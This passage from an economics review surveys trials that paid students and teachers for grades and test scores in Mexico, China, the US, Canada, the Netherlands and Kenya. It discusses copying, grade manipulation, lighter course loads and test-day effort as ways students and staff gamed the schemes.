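Teacher pay raised the exam scores of the 2008 entrants by no more than 0.04σ in any year, so the combined scheme's effect was much larger than the sum of the effects of teacher pay and student pay. The journal version, *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers* (Behrman, Parker and Todd, 2015), gives the same ranking of the three schemes.

Two members of the team, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, developed a model that could produce this pattern. It assumes that students don't mind doing a bare minimum of work, that they must overcome a fixed reluctance to do any more, and that good teaching doesn't help students who do only the minimum. A bonus for teachers alone then achieves little, because too few students respond. A bonus for students gets them to do more than the minimum, and a bonus for teachers then helps too. This resembles Fryer's idea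 that effort needs complementary inputs.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the combined scheme also paid students and teachers for the results of their classmates and colleagues. These payments made up about a quarter of what students and mathematics teachers earned. *Encouraging classroom peer interactions* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in Beijing in which cooperation raised scores. Weak primary-school students sat next to strong ones, and the pairs whose weaker member improved most won prizes. The weak students' scores rose by about 0.27σ on the test that decided the prizes. Offering prizes to weak students alone had no detectable effect.

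### What monitors could prevent

One outside monitor per class was not enough to stop copying in the Mexican trial. All the schools had the same monitoring, so the trial can't show how much copying the monitors prevented. The rules seem to have worked better against cheating by teachers, who never handled the papers.

Adults who control the scoring can manipulate it. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied New York's high school exit exams, where graders often raised scores that fell just short of an important cut-off until reforms ended the practice. Having a score inflated raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10 points. Some students were apparently worse off for passing a course they hadn't mastered.

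A few schools accounted for most of the copying in Mexico, so extra monitors in those schools might have stopped much of it at little cost. César Martinelli suggests replacing large cash payments with smaller ones, books or college scholarships, which he expects to appeal more to students who want to learn. In the copying model, a smaller payment reduces both the temptation to copy and the reward for studying. Making copying harder or riskier avoids that trade-off.

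### A Chinese trial that found no link

*Do Pay-for-Grades Programs Encourage Student Academic Cheating?* (Li and Zhou, 2019) found no relationship between payment and cheating. Li and Zhou randomly assigned 82 classrooms in 11 Chinese primary schools to a pay-for-grades program or a control group and used a statistical algorithm to detect cheating. They found a worrying amount of it overall. The schools served the children of migrant workers, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Do Pay-for-Grades Programs Encourage Student Cheating?* (2017).

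This may be part of the Beijing experiment that offered prizes to weak students alone. Li and colleagues ran that program in 47 classes and used 35 others as controls, for a total of 82, although they report a different number of schools. The student who improved most over one semester won 100 yuan, about $13, and two runners-up won 50 yuan each. With ten eligible students in a class, the prizes averaged less than $3 per student.

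If this was the same program, several differences could explain why payment increased cheating in Mexico but not in China. The Chinese prizes were much smaller, and most eligible students could expect to win nothing. The prizes didn't raise scores either, so students may have ignored them. Cheating was also common in the control classrooms. If copying takes little effort and carries little risk, students willing to copy will already be doing it, and a small prize will tempt few others. A trial with 82 classrooms might also miss a modest increase in cheating.

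The Chinese result is good evidence that paying for grades doesn't always increase cheating, but little evidence about the effects of large payments that continue for years. The Chinese program lasted one semester and had one payout, while in Mexico most of the increase in copying came after the first payout.

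## College students: grade thresholds, lighter loads and easier courses

Students gamed the Mexican exam by copying. College students paid for their grade average have other ways to game it, most of which break no rule. They decide how many courses to take and which ones, and they can often withdraw from a course that is going badly. Chicago's ninth graders, whose grades rose slightly without any change in test scores, had much less choice.

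An American grade point average (GPA) is the average of a student's course grades, with an A worth 4, a B worth 3, a C worth 2 and a D worth 1. Suppose a scholarship requires a GPA of 3.0, and a student is on track for one A, three Bs and a D in chemistry.

| Choice | Grades | GPA | Total grade points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chemistry | A, B, B, B, D | 2.80 | 14 |
| Drop chemistry | A, B, B, B | 3.25 | 13 |
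| Replace it with an easier course | A, B, B, B, B | 3.20 | 16 |

Dropping chemistry saves the scholarship, but the student learns nothing extra and will know less chemistry. If a student has *n* courses with an average of *G*, dropping one with a grade of *g* changes the average to *G* + (*G* − *g*)/(*n* − 1). Here the new average is 2.8 + 1.8/4 = 3.25. The average rises whenever the dropped grade is below it. Paying for total grade points would remove the reason to drop chemistry, but not the reason to replace it with an easier course.

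### Georgia's HOPE scholarship

Since 1993, Georgia's HOPE scholarship has covered tuition, fees and a book allowance at the state's public colleges for residents who earned a B average in high school. Students need a 3.0 GPA to keep it. *Student Responses to Merit Scholarship Retention Rules* (Cornwell, Lee and Mustard, 2004) studied about 31,000 freshmen who entered the University of Georgia between 1989 and 1997.

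The researchers compared two groups of students without randomly assigning them. They measured how residents' behavior changed after 1993 and subtracted the change among out-of-state students, who could not get the scholarship. The result is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the scholarship. This is plausible because the gaps between them were stable before 1993 and widened as the state relaxed and then removed the scholarship's income limit.

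Two of the scholarship's rules gave students a reason to take lighter loads. Courses a student withdrew from did not count toward the GPA. The first GPA check came after 45 credits, a full load for one year, and the scholarship had no time limit, so a freshman who took one course fewer would reach the check a term late and receive another term of funding, regardless of grades.

| Freshman-year outcome | Estimated effect of HOPE |
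|---|---|
| Enrolled in a full load | −4.2 percentage points |
| Withdrew from a course | +4.2 percentage points |
| Completed a full load | −6 percentage points |
| Credits completed | Almost 1 fewer |

Before HOPE, 64 percent of resident freshmen completed a full load. A loss of one credit was only a fifth of a typical course, but over five years the losses added up to about 3,100 courses.

The response varied with the GPA that Cornwell and colleagues predicted for each freshman from information such as high school grades and test scores. The share completing a full load fell by 12.0 percentage points among students with a predicted GPA below 2.7, and by 8.4 points among those between 2.7 and 3.3. It rose by 7.7 points among those at 3.3 or above, though this estimate is less precise. Students near the 3.0 threshold mostly signed up for fewer courses, while the weakest students also withdrew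 from more courses.

Residents also took more summer credits, with increases of 63 percent in the first summer after enrollment and about 45 percent in the second, though both estimates are just short of statistical significance. Before HOPE, freshmen averaged higher grades in summer (2.89) than in the fall (2.57), even though summer students had slightly lower admission test scores. Easier grading is one likely reason, but students taking only one or two courses can also give each more attention.

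It's less clear how much learning students lost. When Cornwell and colleagues compared only the classes that entered in 1990 and 1995, residents completed about 1.5 fewer credits in their first year because of HOPE but 2 more in their second, so they seem to have postponed courses instead of giving them up. The analysis of all the classes together shows no such second-year recovery. Residents' grades improved relative to other students', with a visible peak at 3.0 in 1995, but harder work, lighter loads and easier courses could all have contributed.

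A state can also require students to complete a minimum number of credits, as West Virginia's PROMISE scholarship does in addition to its grade requirement. Judith Scott-Clayton found that the scholarship raised credits, grades and the chance of earning a degree, partly because students worked to meet the credit requirement (cited in Carruthers and Ozek, 2013). Angrist, Oreopoulos and Williams (2014), in *When Opportunity Knocks, Who Answers?*, add that credits and grades rose only in the first three years, when students had to meet a minimum GPA to keep the money. This suggests that the conditions mattered more than the extra income.

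### Threshold pay and linear pay

HOPE uses threshold pay, which gives a fixed reward for reaching a certain score and nothing extra for exceeding it. Linear pay gives the same amount for every additional point. The table shows what a student would earn for raising one course grade by five points under three rules.

| Improvement | $500 for reaching 70 | $20 for every point | $100 for reaching 70, plus $20 for each point above it |
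|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 60 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 67 to 72 | $500 | $100 | $140 |
| 85 to 90 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

A grade threshold gives students just below it a strong reason to work, but gives none to students who are certain to reach or miss it. Few students can predict their grades exactly, so the incentive also affects those who expect to finish somewhat above or below the threshold. A student who expects 65 but could plausibly get anything from 55 to 75 has something to gain from working if the threshold is within that range.

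Students are most tempted to game a threshold when they are just below it, as with the cut-offs on the Mexican exam. Paying the same amount for each point weakens that temptation, but much of the money then goes to points that students would have earned anyway, as it did in New York's program.

### STAR: averaging only the best courses

The Student Achievement and Retention project, or STAR, offered threshold pay to first-year students at a Canadian commuter campus in 2005–06. Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos (2009), in *Incentives and Services for College Achievement*, excluded the quarter of students with the best high school grades and randomly divided the other 1,656 into four groups:

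- Services (250 students): access to older students as advisers and to study groups that taught skills such as note-taking.
- Money (250 students): up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, about a year's tuition, for good grades.
- Both (150 students).
- Neither (1,006 students): the control group.

Students in the lowest quarter of high school grades could earn $5,000 for a B average or $1,000 for a C+. The other groups had higher targets. A full load was five credits, but to limit the incentive to take fewer courses, the program required at least four courses a term and averaged only a student's best four credits. In the chemistry example, the student would average 3.25 with or without the D. The rule removed the reward for dropping a fifth course, but it also let students neglect that course without reducing their award.

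Angrist and colleagues found little sign that students had chosen lighter loads or easier courses. Students offered money attempted about as many credits as the control group and did not avoid mathematics and science courses. Men offered money alone took slightly more of these courses, whereas gaming would have meant taking fewer. In focus groups, students said the money had not influenced their choice of courses.

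The table gives the effects on GPA in points, with standard errors in parentheses. Nobody received money for second-year grades.

| Offer | Women, first year | Women, second year | Men, first year | Men, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 0.002 (0.080) | 0.090 (0.092) | 0.017 (0.102) | −0.021 (0.121) |
| Money | 0.038 (0.080) | 0.030 (0.085) | −0.144 (0.098) | −0.081 (0.108) |
| Both | 0.244 (0.111) | 0.276 (0.106) | 0.016 (0.146) | −0.170 (0.161) |

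Grades improved only among women offered both money and services, by about 0.3 standard deviations in each year. These women also earned more credits in the first year, so they did not raise their averages by taking lighter loads. Because the gain lasted after the payments stopped, Angrist and colleagues conclude that the women developed better study habits, though they did not necessarily learn more about their subjects. Second-year grades are a useful check but weaker evidence than an unrewarded test, because students still choose their courses and professors still set the grades.

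STAR comes close to testing Fryer's leading explanation for New York, that students didn't know how to raise their scores. It paid two groups and offered only one of them help with studying. Among women, the group offered help had higher GPAs, and the difference is statistically significant, which supports the explanation. The men's results don't support it, but in the group offered both money and help, only 29 percent of men used the help, compared with 53 percent of women.

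The women's gains were most visible below the grades that earned money, so few of them collected more as a result. If students had simply pushed their averages over a threshold, we would expect more of the women to have earned extra money.

### Opportunity Knocks: pay for each course

In 2008–09, Angrist, Oreopoulos and Williams tested a mostly linear scheme called Opportunity Knocks on a similar campus. It paid $100 for each course grade of at least 70 percent, plus $20 for each point above 70. A student with 75 percent in each of ten courses would earn $2,000. From 1,271 first- and second-year students who had applied for financial aid, the researchers randomly chose 400 to receive the offer, along with advice by email from older students.

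A bad grade in one course did not reduce the payment for another, so students had no reason to drop a course to protect an average. They could still gain by choosing easier courses, but Angrist and colleagues found no difference between the groups in the number, difficulty or subject of their courses. This evidence is limited because students had registered for courses before the draw and had less opportunity to switch.

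The offer had almost no effect on overall GPA. The estimate is 0.019 points with a standard error of 0.042, which rules out gains much above 0.1σ. Among second-year students, the number of courses with a grade of at least 70 rose by 0.57, from a little over five. The increase was larger, at 0.81 courses, among second-year students who had correctly calculated a sample payment before the trial. First-year students did not respond to the offer.

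Second-year women's gains were concentrated at grades of 72 to 74. Angrist and colleagues say this could be because students who would otherwise have just missed 70 did extra work or negotiated with their professors. Second-year men improved over a wider range, from about 60 to 75, which is harder to explain by negotiation. These patterns could partly be luck. The researchers divided students into four groups by sex and year. They calculate that if the program did nothing, there would be a 28 percent chance that at least one group would show an effect on earnings as statistically significant as the second-year men's.

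Control students would have earned an average of $1,330 under the Opportunity Knocks rules, compared with about $400 under STAR's. The larger expected payments did not produce a larger effect on GPA. Opportunity Knocks also offered less help with studying, because the researchers had dropped STAR's study groups after few students attended them.

### Amsterdam: a prize with no easy courses

At the University of Amsterdam, first-year economics and business students could not choose easier courses because all 14 were compulsory. Most exams were multiple-choice, which left little room for lenient grading. Only about 20 percent of students normally passed every course within the year. In 2001–02, Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw randomly offered 249 students €681, €227 or nothing for passing every course within the year (*The effect of financial rewards on students' achievement*).

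In the randomized trial, 23 percent of the students offered €681 passed the first year, compared with 20 percent in each of the other groups, a difference that chance could easily explain. In an earlier program, the university offered €454 to econometrics students, and the share passing the first year rose from 28 to 50 percent. But that program had no control group, so a stronger class or easier exams could have caused the increase.

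The average hides a difference by ability, which the researchers measured by secondary school mathematics grades. A full year was worth 42 credits.

| Students and outcome | €681 | €227 | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger in mathematics, passed the year | 45% | 39% | 33% |
| Weaker in mathematics, passed the year | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Stronger in mathematics, credits | 32.8 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Weaker in mathematics, credits | 17.0 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

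These differences were not statistically significant in the early version of the paper. The published version, *The effect of financial rewards on students' achievement* (2010), concludes that the rewards helped high-ability students and harmed low-ability ones, and that both effects were larger after three years.

A threshold can explain why only strong students responded, since few weak students had a realistic chance of passing everything, but it can't explain why weak students did worse. The published version suggests that the reward damaged their intrinsic motivation. Another possible explanation is discouragement, which Fryer and colleagues suggested for weak students in Houston. Students may have tried for the prize, failed early exams and given up.

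### Whether students study more

Leuven and colleagues also asked students how many hours they had studied. The groups offered rewards reported no more hours than the control group, although 37 percent of students offered €681 said the reward had made them work harder.

*Financial Incentives and Educational Investment* (Barrow and Rouse, 2013) found a clearer response in a field experiment in California and New York. The experiment offered college students scholarships for meeting performance, enrollment or attendance targets. These students reported spending more time on their studies and less on work and leisure. The effects ended once students were no longer eligible for the money, but their interest in learning did not decline. According to the published version, the conditions attached to the money seem to have motivated students more than the money itself.

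This is some of the most direct evidence that payments can make college students work harder. But it relies on students' own reports of how they spent their time, and students who study more can still choose easier courses.

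## Cash offered minutes before a test: higher scores without new learning

College students who were paid for grades had a whole term to study more. Students who first hear about the money as a test begins have no time to study, so any rise in their scores must come from trying harder on the test (or from copying, if they can see one another's answers). Several teams of economists have used such surprise offers to measure how much students hold back on tests that don't matter to them.

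### An envelope with 25 one-dollar bills

In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) made a surprise cash offer to students in two American and four Shanghai high schools just before a mathematics test. The test lasted 25 minutes and had 25 questions from past rounds of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Shanghai had ranked first in mathematics on the 2012 PISA, and the United States 36th.

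Beforehand, students knew only that they would take part in an experiment on decision-making. Just before the test, students in the randomly chosen treatment group opened envelopes containing 25 one-dollar bills. The experimenters told them that the money was theirs but that they would lose a dollar for each wrong or blank answer, and collected what each student owed as soon as the test ended. As the American Economic Association's *Putting forth their best effort?* (2019) points out, this amounts to paying $1 for each correct answer. Students in Shanghai received 90 yuan, which the team calculated from Big Mac prices to be worth about as much as $25, and lost 3.6 yuan for each wrong or blank answer.

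An earlier version of the study, by Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), gives detailed results for 447 American students and for 280 students in three of the Shanghai schools:

| Outcome | US, no money | Effect of money | Shanghai, no money | Effect of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 25 | 10.22 | +1.36 | 20.76 | +0.22 |
| Questions 1–13 attempted | 96.2% | −2.2 points | 99.8% | −0.6 points |
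| Questions 14–25 attempted | 64.0% | +10.2 points | 96.2% | −2.4 points |
| Attempted questions answered correctly | 51.6% | +3.9 points | 86.1% | +1.9 points |

The American effects are statistically significant except for the small drop in attempts on the first half of the test. In Shanghai, only the trivial drop on the first half is significant.

The American gain was 0.20σ, or 0.23σ without adjusting for students' age, sex and ethnicity. Both figures are measured against the spread of scores across the two countries combined. The gain is 0.24σ to 0.28σ when measured against the narrower spread among unpaid American students. These students had learned nothing new, but by Kraft's standards an education program that raised scores this much would count as a large success.

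Paid students seem to have worked more carefully at first and then kept going when unpaid students gave up. Guessing doesn't explain their higher scores. A wrong answer scored no lower than a blank, so they had every reason to guess, but 12 of the 25 questions weren't multiple choice. On the first half of the test, paid students also attempted no more questions than unpaid students but got 4.1 percentage points more of their attempts right.

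The extra effort raised scores mainly among students who already knew the material. Gneezy and colleagues predicted each American student's score from earlier exams and personal characteristics. The money led students at all levels to attempt about one more question. Students with predicted scores above about 11 gained 2.24 correct answers, while those with lower predicted scores gained 0.79, which was not statistically significant. In the lowest track, the average score was 6.1 without money and 6.4 with it.

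### Why Shanghai's scores didn't move

The most likely explanation is that students in Shanghai were already trying hard, since those not offered money attempted 98 percent of the questions. A lack of room to improve seems less likely, because unpaid students in the weakest of the three schools averaged 17.5, well short of a perfect score, and paid students there averaged 17.6. The 2017 version reported a gain of 1.13 questions among Shanghai boys, just short of statistical significance, but the gain disappeared when the team added the fourth school.

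Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same extra effort on the real PISA would raise the American mathematics score by 22 to 24 points, enough to move the country from 36th to 19th in 2012. That ranking assumes that students' effort in every other country would stay the same. The two American schools, one of them a private boarding school, were also not a representative sample. Effort accounted for only a small part of the gap with Shanghai in this experiment, and even the paid Americans averaged fewer than 12 correct answers.

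*Assessments in Education* (2022), a review of the field, cites a much larger estimate of the role of effort. Fuchsman, Sass and Zamarro concluded that differences in effort explain 32 to 38 percent of the variation in PISA scores between countries. They judged effort partly by how many questions students skipped on the survey that accompanies the test. Low ability can look like low effort on such measures, because a student who reads poorly may skip questions too. Experiments with surprise offers avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which students are offered money.

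### Twenty dollars for beating an earlier score

Levitt, List and colleagues (2016), in *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, made surprise offers to students in three low-performing school districts in and around Chicago. Between 2009 and 2011, more than 5,700 students from second to tenth grade took their schools' usual computerized diagnostic tests, which had no consequences for them. Just before the test, the person in charge promised a reward to everyone who beat their previous score, and those who did received it right after the test.

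| Reward | Effect on score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.009σ | 0.042 |
| $20 | 0.093σ | 0.030 |
| $20 given first, taken back if no improvement | 0.153σ | 0.031 |
| Trophy costing about $3 | 0.044σ | 0.032 |
| Trophy given first, taken back if no improvement | 0.115σ | 0.041 |

Because $20 raised scores and $10 did not, Levitt and colleagues conclude that students knew how to do better but needed a large enough reward to try. New York's students seemed not to know how to raise their scores, but it is easier to know how to concentrate than how to learn fractions. The team equates the gain from $20 with about five months of learning, so a change in effort between two tests can look like months of learning.

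Two of the rewards were used to test whether students work harder to avoid losing something than to gain the same thing, a tendency called loss aversion. The estimated effects are larger when students could lose the reward, but the difference is not statistically significant. Levitt and colleagues had reported no extra response to losses in their 2012 working paper, so the evidence that students try harder when they could lose the reward is weak.

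The last of the five rounds of testing, held in Chicago's public schools in winter 2011, supplied more than half of all the scores and showed almost no effect from any reward. With all statistical adjustments, the estimated effect of offering $20 was −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. The team searched for mistakes in the data and found none. Students hadn't simply grown used to the offers, because those hearing one for the first time didn't respond either. Surprise offers of money can therefore raise scores substantially, but not reliably.

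Twenty dollars also raised scores more in mathematics (0.246σ) than in reading (0.052σ). Extra effort on test day could therefore explain why the Ohio payments raised scores only in mathematics, where the gain was small enough for effort to account for all of it.

### Payment a month later

In the fall of 2010, some Chicago students heard the same offers, except that the reward would come a month after the test. None of the four delayed rewards had a statistically significant effect. Levitt and colleagues call this perhaps their most striking finding and write that "all motivating power of incentives vanishes" with a delay.

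The separate estimates can't support such a strong claim. Only 44 to 168 students received each delayed offer, and the interval for the delayed $20 runs from about −0.23σ to 0.17σ, which includes the effect of paying immediately. Combining the rewards gives better evidence, and the delayed ones together did significantly worse than the immediate ones.

If students discounted the future at a steady rate, that rate would have to exceed 800 percent a year to explain the difference. Present bias is a more plausible explanation. Some students may also have doubted that they would be paid.

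The result is some evidence that present bias kept New York's students from responding to payments that came weeks later. If a month's wait can remove the incentive to concentrate for an hour, it could easily remove the incentive to study for several weeks. But New York also paid very little for improvement, so the delay may not have been the main reason.

### Ninety dollars and nine weeks of tutoring

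A trial led by the economist Jeffrey Livingston gave students time to learn as well as an incentive to try. According to NPR's *Paying Students May Raise Test Scores, But The Lesson Is Not Over*, the trial offered about nine weeks of tutoring to children who were at risk of failing the state tests at nine elementary and middle schools in Chicago Heights, Illinois. If a child did well on a test of about 20 questions, $90 went to the child, a parent or the tutor, or was split among them. Tutors reminded the children of the reward throughout, including just before the test.

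The rewards raised scores by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. The gains were most consistent on the easiest questions, which suggests that children were checking their work more carefully. But the children expected the offer, so they could also have learned more before the test, and those who were behind might have learned the easiest material first.

Within a week, the same children took an official, unrewarded test of the same material. List, Livingston and Neckermann (2018), who appear to describe the same trial in *Do Financial Incentives Crowd Out Intrinsic Motivation to Perform on Standardized Tests?*, found no gain on that test and possibly a loss. On its own, this would suggest that the children had learned nothing and had tried harder only when money was at stake.

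A year later, however, children from the rewarded groups did better than the control group on the same unrewarded test. List and colleagues conclude that the money had temporarily reduced the children's motivation to do well without it. If so, the children had learned something during the tutoring that the first unrewarded test did not detect. But a gain that appears only after a year could have other causes, including better study habits or luck.

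### How effort distorts a measured gain

A simple formula shows how effort can make a trial's results too high or too low. Let *k* be the score a student would get by trying as hard as possible, and *e* the share of that score the student actually achieves. The student's score is then *ek*. With subscript 1 for the group in the reward program and 0 for the control group, the measured gain is

*e*₁*k*₁ − *e*₀*k*₀ = *e*₀(*k*₁ − *k*₀) + *k*₁(*e*₁ − *e*₀)

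The first term is learning, reduced by the control group's lack of effort. The second is the difference in effort between the groups, which does not reflect learning.

Suppose that one standard deviation is 10 points and that control students could score 50 but achieve only 92 percent of that, or 46. In these invented cases, students in the reward program either learn nothing or learn enough to raise their best possible score to 52:

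| Final test | Reward program | Control group | Measured gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, nothing learned | 96% of 50 = 48.0 | 46.0 | 0.20σ | 0 |
| Paid, some learning | 96% of 52 = 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.39σ | 0.20σ |
| Unpaid, equal effort | 92% of 52 = 47.8 | 46.0 | 0.18σ | 0.20σ |
| Unpaid, program students try less | 88% of 52 = 45.8 | 46.0 | −0.02σ | 0.20σ |

In the first case, the whole 0.2σ gain comes from effort. A paid test can overstate learning because only the paid group has a reason to try, which is why Behrman and colleagues estimated bounds on the effect of test-day effort in Mexico. The measured gain is nearly the same in the third case, where students did learn more, so the size of a gain doesn't show whether it came from learning or effort.

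An unpaid test can understate what students know, but a comparison between two groups is still fairly accurate if both hold back equally. In the third case, the trial understates the real gain by only 8 percent. Douglas Harris, who studies financial incentives in education, made a similar point to NPR about rating teachers by their students' progress. If students have no special incentive on either test, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the bias.

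The fourth case is more serious because a reward program can itself reduce effort on unpaid tests. Levitt and colleagues found signs of this among students offered $10, who scored roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower on later unpaid tests. Most of these estimates are not statistically significant individually, but they are jointly significant. The larger cash rewards and the trophies had no consistent effect of this kind.

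Low effort on unpaid tests is unlikely to explain New York's lack of gains, because scores there didn't rise on the paid tests either. Chicago's results are less certain because its only test was unpaid. If paying ninth graders for grades made them less willing to try on that test, they may have learned more than their scores suggest.

Differences in effort may also explain some gaps between scores on high-stakes and low-stakes tests in schools that don't pay students. Brian Jacob's study of Chicago found that scores on the two kinds of test diverged over several years. Levitt and colleagues suggest that teachers had become better at persuading students to take the high-stakes test seriously, and that the students' extra effort did not carry over to the low-stakes test.

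Researchers could reduce the distortion by surprising both groups with a cash offer at the final test. Control students, who had never been paid, would then have the same reason to try as everyone else. At the American rate of up to $25 per student, this would cost far less than Chicago's payments for grades.

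## Kenya: a scholarship for top exam scores that produced lasting gains

In 2001 and 2002, sixth-grade girls in western Kenya could win a scholarship by doing well on their year-end exams. They had months to study, unlike students who hear about a reward as the test begins. Scores rose in the larger of the two districts, and girls there were still ahead on unrewarded tests four to five years later.

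### The competition

*Incentives to Learn* (Kremer, Miguel and Thornton, 2009) studied 127 primary schools, 69 in Busia district and 58 in neighboring Teso. A Dutch charity, ICS Africa, offered the scholarship in 64 of them, chosen at random. In each district, the winners were the top-scoring 15 percent of sixth-grade girls in those schools. For each of the next two years, the charity paid $6.40 to a winner's school for fees and $12.80 to her family for supplies. The total, about $38, was nearly a tenth of Kenya's annual GDP per person. The charity also honored the winners at school assemblies.

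The exam was the district's usual one and covered English, Swahili, mathematics, science, and geography and history. It helped prepare students for the national exam that decides who enters secondary school. One group of girls competed in 2001 and a second in 2002. Only girls who had enrolled before the announcement could win, so nobody had a reason to change schools. *Incentives to Learn*, an earlier Education Next article by the same researchers, points out that girls competed against the whole district, so the contest was less likely to discourage classmates from helping one another.

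### Gains among girls who were unlikely to win

The table gives the effect on girls' exam scores in the year they competed, with standard errors in parentheses. The second column leaves out schools that withdrew or lacked earlier scores.

| District | All girls with scores | Adjusted for the school's earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.19σ (0.11) | 0.15σ (0.06) |
| Busia | 0.27σ (0.16) | 0.25σ (0.08) |
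| Teso | 0.09σ (0.14) | 0.01σ (0.08) |

The unadjusted gains for Busia and for the two districts combined are marginally significant. The adjustment halves the standard errors, which makes the evidence for a gain in Busia much stronger.

A girl's earlier scores largely determined her chance of winning, but they did not determine how much she gained. For the first group of girls, the results by earlier score were:

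| Earlier score | Chance of winning | Effect in Busia |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 55% | 0.08σ (0.16) |
| Second quarter | 13% | 0.29σ (0.11) |
| Third quarter | 5% | 0.19σ (0.13) |
| Bottom quarter | 3% | 0.23σ (0.30) |

Only the second quarter's gain is statistically significant on its own, so the ranking of the groups could be due to chance. Boys, who were not eligible for the scholarship, may have gained too. Their adjusted effect in Busia is 0.15σ, with a standard error of 0.09σ.

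Better teacher attendance could explain why students with little or no chance of winning improved. On unannounced visits, teachers in the scholarship schools were present 4.8 percentage points more often than those in the comparison schools. In Busia the difference was 7.0 points, roughly halving absences. Kremer and colleagues cite an Indian study in which a 10-point rise in teacher attendance raised scores by 0.10σ. If that holds in Kenya, 7 points would account for about a quarter of the girls' gain in Busia, or a little under half if only sixth-grade teachers improved their attendance. Students may also have learned from harder-working classmates, and some weak students may have overestimated their chances.

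### Missing students in Teso

In June 2001, lightning struck a school in Teso, killing seven students and injuring 27. The school was not in the scholarship program, but ICS Africa ran another project there, and some residents linked the charity to the lightning. Education Next reports that the charity had its headquarters in Busia and employed mostly Luhya, the main ethnic group there. Five schools in Teso and one in Busia left the trial.

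Partly as a result, only 62 percent of the first group of girls in Teso's scholarship schools took the 2001 exam, compared with 76 percent in the comparison schools. The scholarship schools were missing more of their strong students, which probably made the program look less effective than it was.

Kremer and colleagues used a method by the economist David Lee to calculate how much the missing students could affect the results. Over both years, 68 percent of girls in Teso's comparison schools had scores, compared with 61 percent in the scholarship schools. To make these shares equal, the method drops about a tenth of the comparison girls with scores. Dropping the lowest scorers gives the smallest possible effect, and dropping the highest scorers gives the largest. The method assumes that the program didn't lead some students to take the exam and others to skip it.

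The resulting bounds for Teso run from −0.17σ to 0.23σ, and sampling error widens the range further, so the program could have lowered scores there, had no effect, or helped nearly as much as in Busia. For the two districts together, the bounds are much narrower, from 0.16σ to 0.22σ.

The second group of girls in Teso took the exam at nearly equal rates in both sets of schools, yet their estimated gain was only 0.04σ. Missing students may not be the whole explanation, but the standard error of 0.16σ is too large to be sure.

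### Checks for gaming

Cramming, cheating and extra effort on exam day should have stopped helping once the prize was gone. In 2002, when the first group of Busia girls could no longer win, they still scored 0.24σ above the comparison group (standard error 0.09σ). The gain remained significant without the scholarship winners, so the scholarship money itself did not cause it. For both districts together, the gain was 0.12σ and not significant. This check is imperfect because younger girls at the same schools were competing that year, so teachers still had a reason to show up. Girls who had learned tricks for this type of exam could also have used them again.

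An exam in February 2003 avoided the first weakness. The government had canceled Teso's 2002 exams because of an election, so ICS Africa wrote a replacement and gave it in Busia as well. The exam determined the second group's scholarships in Teso but had no consequences for students in Busia. The first group of Busia girls scored 0.19σ higher than the comparison group (standard error 0.07σ). But ICS Africa had modeled the exam on the government's, so better exam technique could still explain the gain.

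Extra coaching sessions would suggest that schools were drilling students. In a 2002 survey, girls competing for the scholarship at the time were 4 percentage points less likely than comparison girls to have had extra coaching in the previous two days. The confidence interval runs from −12 to 4 points, which rules out a large increase at the time of the survey. The survey could have missed a burst of coaching just before the exam.

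An earlier trial in the same districts did find such drilling. ICS Africa offered teachers prizes for their students' results on the same type of exam (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010, *Teacher Incentives*). By the second year, headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, but teachers did not come to school more often. Scores rose by 0.14σ on the government exam but did not rise on a mostly fill-in-the-blank test that earned no prizes, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

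The evidence against cheating is weaker. Outside monitors supervised the exams and recorded no cheating at any school in the scholarship trial, but they would not have recorded cheating that they allowed. In the trial that Glewwe and colleagues describe, teachers at one school conspired with the monitors to help students cheat. Kremer and colleagues also found that scores had not bunched together, as they would have if teachers had handed out answers. But a few students copying from their neighbors would hardly change the spread of scores. Researchers in Mexico detected such copying by comparing students' answers, but Kremer and colleagues report no such comparison.

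If students were cramming, they might have come to school more often just before the exams. Girls' attendance in Busia rose by about 3 percentage points, and the effects on attendance did not differ significantly between the three terms of 2002. But the researchers made only one unannounced visit per term, so they would probably have missed a rise in attendance in the final week, and attendance records would not show whether students crammed at home.

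Finally, teachers might have neglected boys to help the girls who could win the scholarship. Kremer and colleagues asked students whether a teacher had called on them in the past two days, and found no sign that teachers favored girls. But more than 80 percent of both sexes said yes, so the researchers could have detected outright neglect this way, but not a teacher who asked girls three questions and boys one. The boys' test scores are better evidence against neglect, since they did not fall in Busia and may have risen.

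### Tests four to five years later

A follow-up study, *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016), tested the Busia girls on different material. Interviewers surveyed about 82 percent of them between 2005 and 2007, when they were 17 to 21 years old, and gave them short tests of English and Swahili vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and spatial reasoning, with no reward for doing well.

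Women from the scholarship schools scored 0.21σ higher on average (standard error 0.09σ). They were also 8.7 percentage points more likely to have attended secondary school, which 30 percent of the control group had done. Among women from schools where few girls were likely to win, the gain in scores was 0.18σ, so scholarship money was probably not the main cause.

The gain on a different test years later is the best evidence that the program produced learning, because cheating in 2001 could not have caused it and knowing how to handle the district exam would have helped little. Some of the gain may have come from the additional schooling, so it does not show how much the girls had learned by the end of sixth grade.

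### Why it may have worked in Kenya

New York's payments for test scores had little effect. Several differences between the two programs might explain why Kenya's scholarship did better, but no trial has tested those differences one at a time, so these explanations are conjecture.

Some Kenyan girls had more money at stake than students in New York. A girl just below the cut-off could win $38 by improving slightly, while a New York fourth grader earned about $14 for a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, in a much richer country. But for a Kenyan girl with a 3 percent chance of winning, expected winnings were only about $1, so the money alone is unlikely to explain gains among the weakest students.

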